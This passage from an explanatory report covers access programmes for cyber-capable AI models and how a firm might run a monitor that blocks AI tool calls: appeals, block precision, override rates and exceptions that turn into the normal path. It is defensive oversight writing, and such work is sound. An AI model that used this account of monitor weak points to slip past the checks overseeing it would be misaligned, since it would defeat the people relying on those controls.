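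Both companies have responded with money and access through intermediaries. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* commits $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support in the United States and abroad. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund for securing open-source software. Help Net Security's *Your security vendor gets the frontier cyber model, you get the findings* (2026) describes an OpenAI programme in which sixteen approved companies, including Accenture and CrowdStrike, use the models on their clients' behalf. This could help a hospital without specialists, but the hospital would have to hire one of the sixteen companies, and the safeguards vary between engagements.

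The companies' weakest answer is to the complaint that approval takes too long in an emergency. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and Red Team Access within two weeks, but says the latter currently takes longer because of demand. It gives qualifying Red Team applicants Defense Access while they wait. Even two days is longer than Hugging Face took to analyse its attack log, and OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme only after the attack. OpenAI encourages other defenders to apply now, which helps those who expect to be attacked.

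Neither company's programme description includes a faster route for an applicant who is already under attack. A provider could offer emergency "break-glass" access, giving any business whose identity it can confirm the equivalent of Defense Access for 48 hours and then reviewing what the business did. Attackers would try to use this route too. But if Anthropic's test is a fair guide, Defense Access would still stop most of their complete operations, so this would be much less risky than opening the Red Team tier.

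### A monthly review of blocks and exceptions

The software firm also needs a routine for correcting the monitor before people give up on it. Each month, someone outside the affected teams should read a random sample of blocked actions and a sample of actions that went ahead under an override or exception. Appeals can't replace the random sample. If 95 of 100 appeals succeed, the firm has learned about 100 blocks that engineers thought were wrong, but very little about the thousands they didn't contest.

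The firm should publish block precision for each type of work, because engineers who see only the average may learn to ignore the blocks most likely to be right. Of the monitor's 4,083 monthly blocks, 83 are correct, a precision of 2%. Suppose 60 of those 83 are among 200 blocked deletions on live databases. Precision is then 30% for those deletions and 0.6% for everything else. The firm can publish these figures without revealing the thresholds that would help someone evade the monitor.

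Reviewers need a deadline for deciding appeals that matches the urgency of the work, perhaps ten minutes during an outage and one working day otherwise. If engineers appeal one block in twenty, the firm will receive about 200 appeals a month, which will take about 17 hours to review at five minutes each. When a reviewer misses the deadline, the appeal should go to a second named person. It shouldn't succeed automatically unless the firm can undo the action, because people would learn to appeal when no reviewer is at work.

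A rule that people nearly always override may be worth retiring, but a high override rate alone doesn't show that removing it is safe. Suppose a reviewer reads 300 actions that one rule blocked and finds none harmful. The true share of harmful actions could still be as high as about 1%. If a harmful action costs $10,000, allowing all of these actions could cost an average of up to $100 per action, which is more than the $50 cost of a wrongful block. The firm should then review more examples or have a colleague approve these actions. If a harmful action costs $1,000, the average is at most $10, so the firm can safely have the rule log these actions instead of blocking them.

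When someone misuses an exception, the firm should narrow it as precisely as the evidence allows. If an engineer uses an outage permit to delete records of his own mistake, the firm can suspend his permits and require a second approver for deleting logs. Cancelling everyone's permits would drive honest colleagues back to unchecked sessions. Anthropic's user limit for Red Team or Specialized Access has this weakness. If an organisation using its developer console exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose verified access until it is back within the limit, which could interrupt people handling an attack.

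An exception is becoming the normal path when people renew it more often than they let it expire. Other warning signs are identical reasons pasted into every request, an approver who approves requests within seconds and never refuses, and new employees who receive an exception on their first day. The firm should also track what share of tool calls run under exceptions. Its ten security testers make 2% of all calls, so if exceptions designed for them cover 20% of calls, other teams are using them.

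A clean record is poor evidence that an exception is safe. AIChE warns that bypassing a device without consequences can give staff a false sense of security. If one call in 10,000 is harmful, an exception covering 500 calls has about a 95% chance of including no harmful calls, even without a substitute safeguard. When a manager asks to renew an exception because nothing went wrong last time, the reviewer should ask whether the substitute safeguard was working.
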